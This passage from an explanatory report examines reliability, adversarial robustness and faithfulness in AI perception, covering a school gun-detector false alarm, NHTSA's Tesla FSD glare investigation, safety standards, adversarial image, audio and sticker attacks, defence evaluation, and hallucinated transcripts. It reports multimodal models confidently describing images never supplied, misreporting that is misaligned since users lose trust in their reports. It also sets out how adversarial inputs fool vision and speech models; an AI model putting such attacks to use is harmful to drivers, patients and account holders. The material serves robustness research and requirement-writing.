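The program mistook the bag for a gun, and the people assigned to check the alert caught the error. The response failed because the alert reached the police and the cancellation did not stop them. A more accurate detector would make such events rarer, but it could not make them very rare, because guns in schools are far less common than things that look like guns. If a district's cameras record one real gun a year and the program raises one false alarm a week, 52 of its 53 alerts are false, so people responding to an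 alert have to treat a false alarm as the usual case.

The Baltimore Banner reported that school officials said the program had worked as intended. That may be true of a detector whose job is to pass doubtful pictures to people, but it is little evidence that the arrangement as a whole is safe. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something goes badly wrong "you have multiple failure points". The school district and the police reviewed their responses and, in a joint statement from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), promised additional steps for staff, including retraining.

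Allen is Black, and his family and others believed the error reflected racial bias. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and rejected that explanation, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Omnilert blamed poor lighting but declined to release the picture, so outsiders cannot easily examine the error.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

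Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, steers and brakes while a driver watches the road. It relies on cameras alone, because Tesla began removing radar from its perception system in mid-2021. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. CBT News reports that the fatal crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, where a Tesla struck a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car after an earlier collision. The Tesla's driver was struggling with sun glare.

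NHTSA found that in several crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FSD also failed to detect that its view had deteriorated, although Tesla had developed a "degradation detection system" for that purpose when it began dropping radar. These errors can easily have the same cause. If FSD uses the same cameras to detect vehicles and to check for poor visibility, glare that hides the car ahead can also cause the visibility check to fail.

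In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, any warning to the driver came immediately before impact, too late to be useful. Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes as often the last step before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars by NHTSA's estimate. In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise an obscured view and alert the driver. A perception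 requirement needs to specify these quantities, but NHTSA gives no values that Tesla must reach.

Many of the other requests are about what drivers understood. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and whether public statements, such as a claim that FSD can drive "in whiteout conditions", are accurate. It wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they had to intervene.

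Nine crashes are not enough to calculate how often FSD fails in glare or fog, because the calculation also requires the number of miles driven in those conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but did not ask it to separate those miles. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

The defect remains alleged. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests. These include requests for the crash data and the material behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects that title with the decision to remove radar. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police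 cars* described the investigation as still under way.

### How the car standards divide the work

The Tempe crash and the glare crashes could happen without a broken part. The NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the Uber car in Tempe. Engineers had designed its software not to apply the braking that would have reduced the impact. Such crashes are hard to address under ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems, typically something like a loose cable that freezes the camera picture.

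ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (2022), covers hazards that arise when every part works but the function is not good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that can make a seemingly adequate function hazardous. They sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They address known hazards by improving the design or narrowing the operational domain, and explore further to find unknown ones. The standard also covers the operator's inattention in the Tempe case, because failing to watch the road is a foreseeable misuse.

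ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before a full standard is ready. ISO/PAS 8800 covers how engineers turn the car's safety requirements into requirements on a learned model, how they collect and label data, and what evidence they need before and after release. If a detector misses wheelchairs, ISO 21448 classifies this as a functional insufficiency, and ISO/PAS 8800 helps engineers trace it to training images that contained no wheelchairs.

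None of the three gives a maximum rate at which a detector may miss pedestrians. The manufacturer has to derive one, as in the calculation above, and persuade others that it is low enough.

### The assurance case and its critics

Manufacturers can set out that justification in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers usually call it a safety case when it concerns safety alone. Kshirsagar describes the method's spread from nuclear power and aerospace to medical devices and autonomous vehicles. Whoever writes the case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that a reader can inspect.

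For Uber's tests, the main claim would have been that the cars could use public roads without unacceptable risk. A smaller claim would have been that the operator watches the road and can take over in time. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, so it had little evidence for that claim. A reader who asked for the evidence could have found the gap before the crash.

Critics object that a company may write the safety case after it has decided to deploy, and then look only for evidence that supports it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the method invites this confirmation bias. One example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review*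 (2009) that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it.

Defenders reply that these faults lie in how organisations prepare safety cases and can be corrected. Organisations can set the acceptable miss rate before testing begins and pay an independent reviewer to look for reasons why the safety claim is false. Leveson herself wanted analysts to try to show that a system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases". After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended requiring developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were voluntary at the time, and having NHTSA evaluate them. The defenders' reply is persuasive if the reviewer can delay or stop deployment, but not if the company can overrule the reviewer.

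### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through redundancy and backup plans. It must also resist attempts to manipulate its training data or inputs. The article sets no figures, so the provider has to justify what is "appropriate" for the intended use.

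These duties do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety law covers.

Article 15 also leaves out some perception systems that readers might expect it to cover. The Act as adopted in 2024 leaves cars to vehicle-approval law, and requirements like those in Article 15 must be taken into account when that law is written. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes biometric checks that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so the article probably would not cover the bank's voice check. It would cover the clinic's transcriber only if the transcriber counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

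Vehicle rules are more specific. UN Regulation 157, which has applied since 2021 to systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision, requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres for speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour. The wet-road calculation above gives 48 metres at that speed. A minimum range alone doesn't limit how often the system may miss something within it.

In the United States, new cars and other light vehicles must have automatic emergency braking from 2029, as Jalopnik notes. NHTSA's 2024 rule requires them to brake for pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. The whole car is tested on a track, so manufacturers can choose their sensors. But the test procedure excludes fog, smoke and driving towards a low sun. A car could pass the test and still fail in the conditions at issue in NHTSA's current investigation of Tesla.

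## Robustness to deliberately altered images and sounds

An attacker can search for the inputs that a detector gets wrong and use only those, whereas fog and low sun occur whether or not the detector can cope with them. Suppose that one in a billion possible stickers would hide a stop sign from a car's camera. Dirt and graffiti will almost never produce the same pattern, so this weakness hardly affects the camera's error rate in ordinary traffic, but someone who finds the sticker can print a thousand copies.

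Reliability is an average over the conditions of use, but robustness to an attacker depends on the worst input the attacker can produce, even if that input would rarely occur naturally. Testers therefore can't establish robustness by driving a test car for more kilometres, and a requirement has to state what the attacker can change.

### What counts as an adversarial input

An adversarial input is an image or sound that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misreads it. The textbook definition limits the size of the alteration. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, write it for a classifier *f*, an image *x* whose correct label is *y*, and an alteration δ:

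*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*, where the size of δ is at most ε

Researchers often measure the size of an alteration by the largest change to any single colour value. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the picture by up to 8 levels out of 255, about 3% of the range, which is hard to see. Another measure is the overall size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

This definition suits small digital changes, which require access to the signal, for example by uploading a picture file. It suits other attacks, such as printed stickers and projected patterns, less well. These can be plainly visible, since people ignore graffiti, but they have to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. A requirement can limit the pattern's area and position, but a limit on each pixel would make little sense.

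An attacker can target a system that interprets sound with changes people don't notice or with sounds they don't understand. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner altered recordings slightly so that a speech recogniser transcribed a phrase of their choice, but the alterations stopped working when the recordings were played through a loudspeaker. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues made sounds that phones recognised as commands but people found hard to understand.

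An attacker can also interfere with the sensor. Bright light can blind a camera, false signals can make lidar or radar register objects that are not there, and ultrasound can make some microphones record speech that nobody in the room heard. The model may interpret the signal it receives correctly, so a more robust model would not necessarily help.

### Why small changes can have large effects

There is no widely accepted explanation for adversarial inputs, according to Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

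One explanation for why tiny changes can fool a model is that a picture contains many values, and small changes to each can add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a model computes its score by multiplying each value by either +*w* or −*w* and adding the results. If random noise moves every value up or down by one level, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 388*w*, because 388 is roughly the square root of 150,528. If an attacker instead raises every value multiplied by +*w* and lowers every value multiplied by −*w*, nothing cancels and the score moves by 150,528*w*, about 388 times as far. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) argued that real models behave enough like such sums for this to explain their weakness. It also explains why a model can pass a test with random noise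 and fail against an attacker who makes changes of the same size.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that models learn "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. They altered pictures slightly so that a model mistook them for another category, labelled them with that wrong category, and trained a new model on them. The new model did well on ordinary pictures, so a picture of a dog altered towards "cat" and labelled "cat" must have contained patterns that help to identify cats.

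Gorton and Lewis favour a third explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, ResNet-18 chooses among 1,000 categories using only 512 numbers, as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out. The features must overlap, so each one slightly activates others. This interference stays small in a natural picture, which contains few features at once, but an attacker can make it add up by combining features that never occur together in nature.

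To test whether superposition, the overlap between features in a network, makes networks easier to attack, Gorton and Lewis built small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more overlap were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced the overlap. In ResNet-18, they could test only the effect of this training, and they had to estimate the overlap from how well a second network reconstructed ResNet-18's internal activity. The evidence that superposition makes full-sized models vulnerable is therefore still indirect.

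The last two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that a model trained to resist attacks discards its non-robust features and so has fewer features to represent. If this is right, the training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, because the discarded features helped the model interpret them.

### Adversarial training and its price

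The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, state it as a minimax problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the loss *L* measures how wrong the model's output is. For each training picture, the program searches for the allowed alteration that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture.

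With the usual ten search steps per picture, a training step takes nine times the normal amount of computation, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Their best model trained on 300 million synthetic pictures to sort the tiny images of CIFAR-10 into ten categories, and it still misclassified about a quarter of the attacked test pictures.

In the 2020 edition of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, an undefended model classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from the ranking with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The table gives the accuracy of the most robust model on each benchmark, in per cent. The last column shows the average loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures across all the defended models, in percentage points.

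| Benchmark | Allowed change | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 per value | 93.6 | 75.3 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 overall, with values from 0 to 1 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 per value | 75.1 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 per value | 78.8 | 62.1 | 8.5 |

For about half of these comparisons, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact design and used a similar one. Among the exact matches, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the ranking may understate what is possible. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that they beat the earlier ImageNet record by 11.4 points after training a large model on a web collection of more than a billion captioned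 pictures.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy on deliberately altered CIFAR-10 images would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

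They also found, in a small study, that people got only about 90% of the attacked pictures right, because some alterations had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. A buyer who demanded 100% on this benchmark would be requiring the model to give some answers that people consider wrong.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists among the method's main limits. For example, a detector that withstands changes of 8 levels per pixel may still miss a person in a boldly patterned coat.

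### Why so many defences failed when others tested them

Carlini and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that researchers have shown to be ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists among the failures ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and all thirteen defences tested in a later re-evaluation. In RobustBench's 2020 ranking, four published defences classified at most 1.35% of attacked images correctly.

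Reported robustness is often too high because the defence stops the test from finding harmful alterations without removing them. Many attacks search for alterations by following the slope of the model's loss, a measure of its error, upward. A defence can make that slope flat or erratic, so the search fails. Its developers then report high robustness because their search was weak, but a search designed for that particular defence still finds the alterations.

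The strength of the attack can change the result greatly even when the allowed alteration stays the same. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested an image-captioning model with a defended vision component called FARE. The model's average caption score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, was 87.6 on unaltered pictures, 39.0 under one attack and 13.0 under a stronger series of attacks.

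A reliable evaluation therefore starts by stating what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows and which wrong report the attacker wants the model to give. The testers should know how the defence works and adapt their attacks to it. They should try several attacks, including some that do not use the model's gradients, and count the model as robust on an image only if it withstands all of them. If the defence adds random noise, their attacks must account for it. They should also report the accuracy of an undefended model, as Bunzel recommends, because readers can't tell from the ranking alone how much accuracy the defence sacrifices.

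RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, which makes results comparable, but the set is not adapted to each new defence. Adapted attacks are still needed. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) found that they could bypass even leading defences that adjust a model's output scores.

Independent testers also need code that runs. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers on defences with public code, but could reproduce only 46 after a few hours' work on each. They then tested whether AI agents could break the defences by themselves, and the best agent succeeded against 21% of the 51 implementations. AI agents have improved a great deal since that test in early 2025, so both testing and attacking defences probably take less work now.

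### The dispute over real roads

Researchers disagree about how much these attacks matter outside the laboratory. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. Later attacks on traffic signs also had high success rates, but most tests used research models.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. Each attack uses stickers meant to stop a car from recognising a sign. The researchers designed the stickers using two openly available detectors because the cars' own software is secret. They put the stickers on stop signs and speed-limit signs and drove past them at 8 kilometres an hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.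 They made three runs for each of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect. In the other two, the same car failed to recognise the stop sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on models that the attacker could not inspect.

Part of the difference may come from how the cars use their detections. Three of the four remembered a sign until they had passed it, even if the researchers showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If it has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign on only 35% of approaches. Memory also makes fake signs more effective. If the car has a 10% chance of mistaking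 a poster for a sign at each of ten such moments, it will display the false sign on 65% of approaches.

When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier attacks to allow for this memory, some success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less. Success rates measured on single video frames can therefore greatly overstate the danger of hidden signs and understate the danger of fake ones.

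The road test is good evidence that a sticker designed on one model often fails on another, but weaker evidence that the cars are secure. Three failed runs rule out only success rates above about 63%, at 95% confidence. The researchers didn't test fake signs on the cars or attack the cars' own software directly, and an attacker who obtained that software could do better. One manufacturer's car failed every time with two of the stickers, which is a serious defect for its owners regardless of the average across cars.

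Those who consider the threat serious also point out that cars and assistants now have more inputs to attack. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on deceiving or jamming cameras, lidar and radar, which their test did not cover. General models that accept pictures are also exposed because an attacker can slightly adjust many thousands of values in a picture, whereas text can be changed only by whole words or word pieces.

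Malik and colleagues tested altered images on LLaVA, an openly available model that answers questions about pictures. Their strongest attack, with pixel changes limited to 8/255 of the full range, reduced the model's average accuracy from 54.6% to zero. In a separate test, the attacks made the model produce a caption of the attacker's choice nearly every time. These results are a worst case because the attackers had full access to the model, which users of a commercial assistant do not have. The model is also fairly small and much older than current assistants.

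When Malik and colleagues retrofitted the standard model with adversarial training, its accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped to 36.5% and its accuracy under the strongest attack remained zero. They got better results by starting with a vision component that had already been adversarially trained on a large web collection. After further adversarial training, that version reached 49.4% on unaltered pictures and 30.2% under attack. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) likewise uses adversarial training in both the initial training of the vision component and the later training on instructions.

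Adding random noise to each picture before LLaVA processed it also helped considerably, even when the attacker knew about the noise and allowed for it. But Malik and colleagues write that noise does not help against attackers who know everything about the defence and adapt to it. Noise may be worth adding to protect against ordinary attackers, but a manufacturer can't rely on it to meet a worst-case requirement.

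### Whether a second kind of input helps

If a car brakes whenever its camera or its radar detects a person, an attacker has to defeat both sensors to hide someone, but can make the car brake when nobody is there by deceiving just one. The reverse holds for a bank that requires both a matching voice and a matching face. An impostor has to pass both checks, but someone who wants to lock out the account holder has to spoil only one.

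Many models that take pictures and sound together have no such explicit rule, because they combine both inputs in one learned function. A strong false signal in the sound can then outweigh correct evidence in the picture. In *Can Audio-Visual Integration Strengthen Robustness under Multimodal Attacks?*, Tian and Xu (2021) attacked models that recognise events in videos and found that combining sight and sound could make the models less robust when an attacker altered both. There seems to be little comparable evidence for current large general models, and the study by Malik and colleagues covers only pictures and text. Until such tests exist, a buyer should treat each added input as another opening for attack, unless the developer can show that an attacker has to alter both inputs to succeed.

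### Wording a requirement that someone can test

For the pedestrian detector, a requirement against printed patterns might read as follows, with invented figures:

*A person wears or carries printed patterns with a total area of up to one square metre, in daylight or under street lamps. An independent team with full access to the detector has 20 working days to find the worst pattern. With that pattern, the detector must still report the person at least 35 metres ahead in 99% of encounters.*

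The 35 metres and the counting by encounters come from the earlier wet-road example. The time limit matters because no team can try every pattern, so a pass shows only that the team didn't find a worse one in that time. The manufacturer can't justify relaxing the 99% by arguing that such patterns are rare in traffic, since the attacker decides how often they appear. The requirement also needs a limit on false braking. A laser aimed at the camera calls for a separate requirement on how quickly the car detects that it has lost its view.

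The bank's voice check needs different limits. If no person listens to the call, an attacker has no reason to keep an alteration quiet, so a limit on its size would exclude realistic attacks. The requirement can limit access and attempts instead:

*An independent team knows how the voice check works but has no recording of the account holder. It may call three times per account over an ordinary telephone line, using any sound. It must gain access to no more than 1 account in 1,000. With the same settings, the check must accept at least 97% of calls from genuine account holders.*

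The condition about recordings excludes replayed and synthetic copies of the account holder's voice, which need an authenticity requirement. The limit applies to each account rather than each call because repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each call has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who calls 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting in. Without the last sentence of the requirement, a voice check that rejected every caller would pass.

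## Faithfulness of a system's report to what it saw or heard

A perception system can report things that never happened even when nobody has tampered with its input. For example, if a clinic's recorder keeps running after everyone has left the room, the transcription software may add words to the patient's record that nobody said. Such a report is unfaithful because nothing in the recording supports it.

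A faithful report matches what the system saw or heard, whereas an accurate one matches the facts. Suppose a door slams while a patient answers a question about allergies, and the transcriber writes "no allergies" because most patients say so. If this patient has none, the record is accurate only by luck, and the transcriber may write the same thing for the next patient, who is allergic to penicillin. If a doctor misstates a dose, a faithful transcript contains the wrong dose. Authenticity is a separate matter of whether the recording itself is genuine, so a transcript can be faithful to a forged recording.

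An ordinary accuracy test counts a lucky guess as a correct answer. To measure faithfulness, a tester has to change or remove the image or sound and see whether the report changes with it.

### Why models fill gaps

Many speech recognisers write a transcript one piece of a word at a time. They choose each piece from the sound and from the words already written, so they combine what they hear with what people usually say. In simplified form:

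odds after hearing = odds from context × how many times better the sound fits

Suppose that in a given sentence doctors say "amoxicillin" nine times as often as "ampicillin", and that this doctor says "ampicillin". If the recording is clear, the sound might fit "ampicillin" 100 times better, so the odds are about 11 to 1 in its favour. If noise reduces that factor to 2, "amoxicillin" becomes more likely, by 9 to 2. If the recording is silent, the factor is 1 and the odds depend only on how often doctors say each word. The transcript reads equally well in all three cases. Training pushes a neural network towards similar behaviour, although the network doesn't do this calculation explicitly.

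Speech recognition models are also trained on hardly any examples whose correct transcript is empty, because developers usually cut training recordings to the parts that contain speech (Zolkepli, 2026, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*).

Losing the sound may not be enough to make a speech recogniser invent fluent text. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled the last stage of sound processing in two recognisers. This changed the transcripts of nearly every recording, but they became garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs the researchers judged was a fluent fabrication.

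A speech recogniser with a stronger language model does not necessarily invent more words. When Ginjala and colleagues silenced parts of recordings, Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser, added 38 times as many words as recognisers built on large language models. Among the recognisers built on large language models, those that heavily compressed the sound before passing it to the language model were more prone to repetition, so the amount of acoustic detail the model receives seems to matter.

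### Invented passages in transcripts

The best-known study of invented text in transcripts, which researchers call hallucination, is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). It tested OpenAI's Whisper service as it was in 2023, using interviews from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran 13,140 segments, averaging 10 seconds, through Whisper twice and looked for passages that differed between the two runs and were longer than the correct transcript. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added instructions from a recipe.

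A manual check found invented content in 187 segments, or 1.4%. At that rate, a ten-minute conversation made up of 60 such segments would have a 57% chance of containing at least one invention, assuming errors are independent. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that was the same in both runs.

The researchers judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful. Some contained violence or sexual innuendo. Others contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" that made the speaker sound like a video presenter.

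Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from speakers without it. Pauses are a likely reason for the difference. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the other speakers, and segments with a larger share of audio without voice were more likely to contain invented text.

By December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced them. Five other companies' services produced none on these segments, but the comparison favours those services. The researchers had chosen the segments because Whisper failed on them, and another recogniser might fail on different ones.

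Later studies used very different recordings. Zolkepli tested Whisper on clips without speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which proposes a way to transcribe whispered speech, tested other speech recognisers on noise.

*NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports rates that the developers of a competing recogniser measured on ordinary speech benchmarks. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check transcripts of earnings-call segments on which seven recognisers disagreed strongly, so their rates describe hard cases rather than everyday use.

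| Recogniser | Recordings | Share with invented text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | Room noise | 61.9% | Zolkepli |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Music | 97.0% | Zolkepli |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Difficult parts of earnings calls | 23.8% | Barański and colleagues |
| Parakeet-TDT v2 | Difficult parts of earnings calls | 33.7% | Barański and colleagues |
| Qwen3-ASR | Noise only | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
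| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | English speech | 0.014% | *NIM4-ASR* |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Speech that mixes languages | 0.345% | *NIM4-ASR* |

Qwen3-ASR invented text in a quarter of the noise files but in only about one in 7,000 English speech samples. A clinic therefore needs to know how much of its audio contains no speech before it can use either figure. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found low hallucination rates for two general speech models on parliamentary speeches, but rates of up to 20% on noisier telephone calls.

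Many of the phrases that speech recognisers invent are short, such as "okay" or "thank you", but a language model that Barański and colleagues used as a judge rated at least a quarter of each recogniser's inventions as severe distortions of meaning. Some appeared in transcripts with a word error rate of only 6.25%, so a low error rate does not rule them out.

General models that accept sound can also invent speech. In one example from *HalluAudio* (2026), models were asked what the speaker said in a clip that contained no intelligible speech. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview produced a sentence about rising tuition costs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported a remark about a movie. Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly answered that there was white noise.

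Developers can train a speech recogniser on recordings without speech so that it invents fewer words, but it may then also drop real ones. One version of Whisper trained this way produced words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's room-noise clips. However, it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases that someone had spoken, and it deleted the speech from 58% of clips with repeated words.

Zolkepli therefore added synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so that the model learned to write "thank you for watching" only when someone says it. The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. It still wrote words on 47.8% of the real recordings that contained no voices and had made Whisper fail.

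A faithfulness requirement for the clinic's transcriber therefore needs two limits. To use illustrative figures, it might allow words to appear in the transcripts of at most 5 of 1,000 recordings of the empty consulting room, and require correct transcripts for at least 950 of 1,000 recordings in which someone says a phrase that transcribers often invent.

### Objects that are not in the picture

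Models that describe pictures make the same kind of mistake. A model that has seen many photographs of desks may mention a keyboard on a desk that has none. One common measure, CHAIR, compares the objects in a caption with a list of those that people marked in the picture:

CHAIR = objects mentioned but absent ÷ all objects mentioned

One measure of a caption's faithfulness is the share of the objects it names that are not in the image. A caption that names a desk, a lamp, a cup and a keyboard scores 25% if only the keyboard is absent. A model can lower its score by writing short captions, and the measure covers only the kinds of object on a set list. Another test, POPE, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a keyboard in the image?" Its hardest version uses questions about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones present, because learned associations are most likely to mislead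 the model there.

Both measures check whether a statement is true of the picture, but not whether the model used the picture to reach it. A model that guesses "keyboard" for every desk will usually be right, even when it hasn't detected a keyboard in the picture.

### Answers given without the image

A more direct test is to withhold the image. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 subject categories and put them to models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without supplying any images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind that testers often use, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

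Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times to diagnose each of several kinds of medical image, but no image was provided. It named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photograph failed to upload could receive a diagnosis of melanoma without learning that the model never had the photograph.

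Asadi and colleagues then gave four models the questions from six published benchmarks without the pictures or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. This figure overstates how much they can infer from the text, because it includes answers that are right by chance. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing would score about 50%. A model that normally scores 70% there would therefore keep about 71% of its accuracy by guessing.

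Other results are harder to explain by chance. The researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Evidently, many answers could be inferred from the wording and structure of the questions.

Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The fall exaggerates the problem, since 15.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter also removes questions that models guessed correctly by luck, and it keeps questions whose text points to a wrong answer. On MMMU-Pro, a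 benchmark of academic questions, GPT-5.1 still answered 67.1% of the remaining questions correctly with the images, so it clearly uses them.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without telling it. Testers who screen questions by telling the model may therefore keep some that it can answer without the image.

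*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answer to a question with and without the image. Matching answers suggest that the model relied on what is usually true rather than on the image, but they don't prove it, because the image may show the usual case. A stronger test uses two images that differ only in the relevant detail, such as the color of a traffic light. If the answer stays the same, the model is not using that detail.

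Training can reduce how often models claim evidence that an image does not support. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports tests of ten models on blank images and on real images that were of the right kind but not the ones the questions were about. After training, the share of answers that claimed unsupported evidence fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped inventing answers for blank images, and the remaining errors involved the wrong images. But the models also refused to answer some questions about valid images.

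Ordinary software can prevent part of the problem by checking that an image file has arrived before passing the question to the model. That check wouldn't catch a picture taken with the lens covered or a scan from the wrong patient.

### When picture and sound disagree

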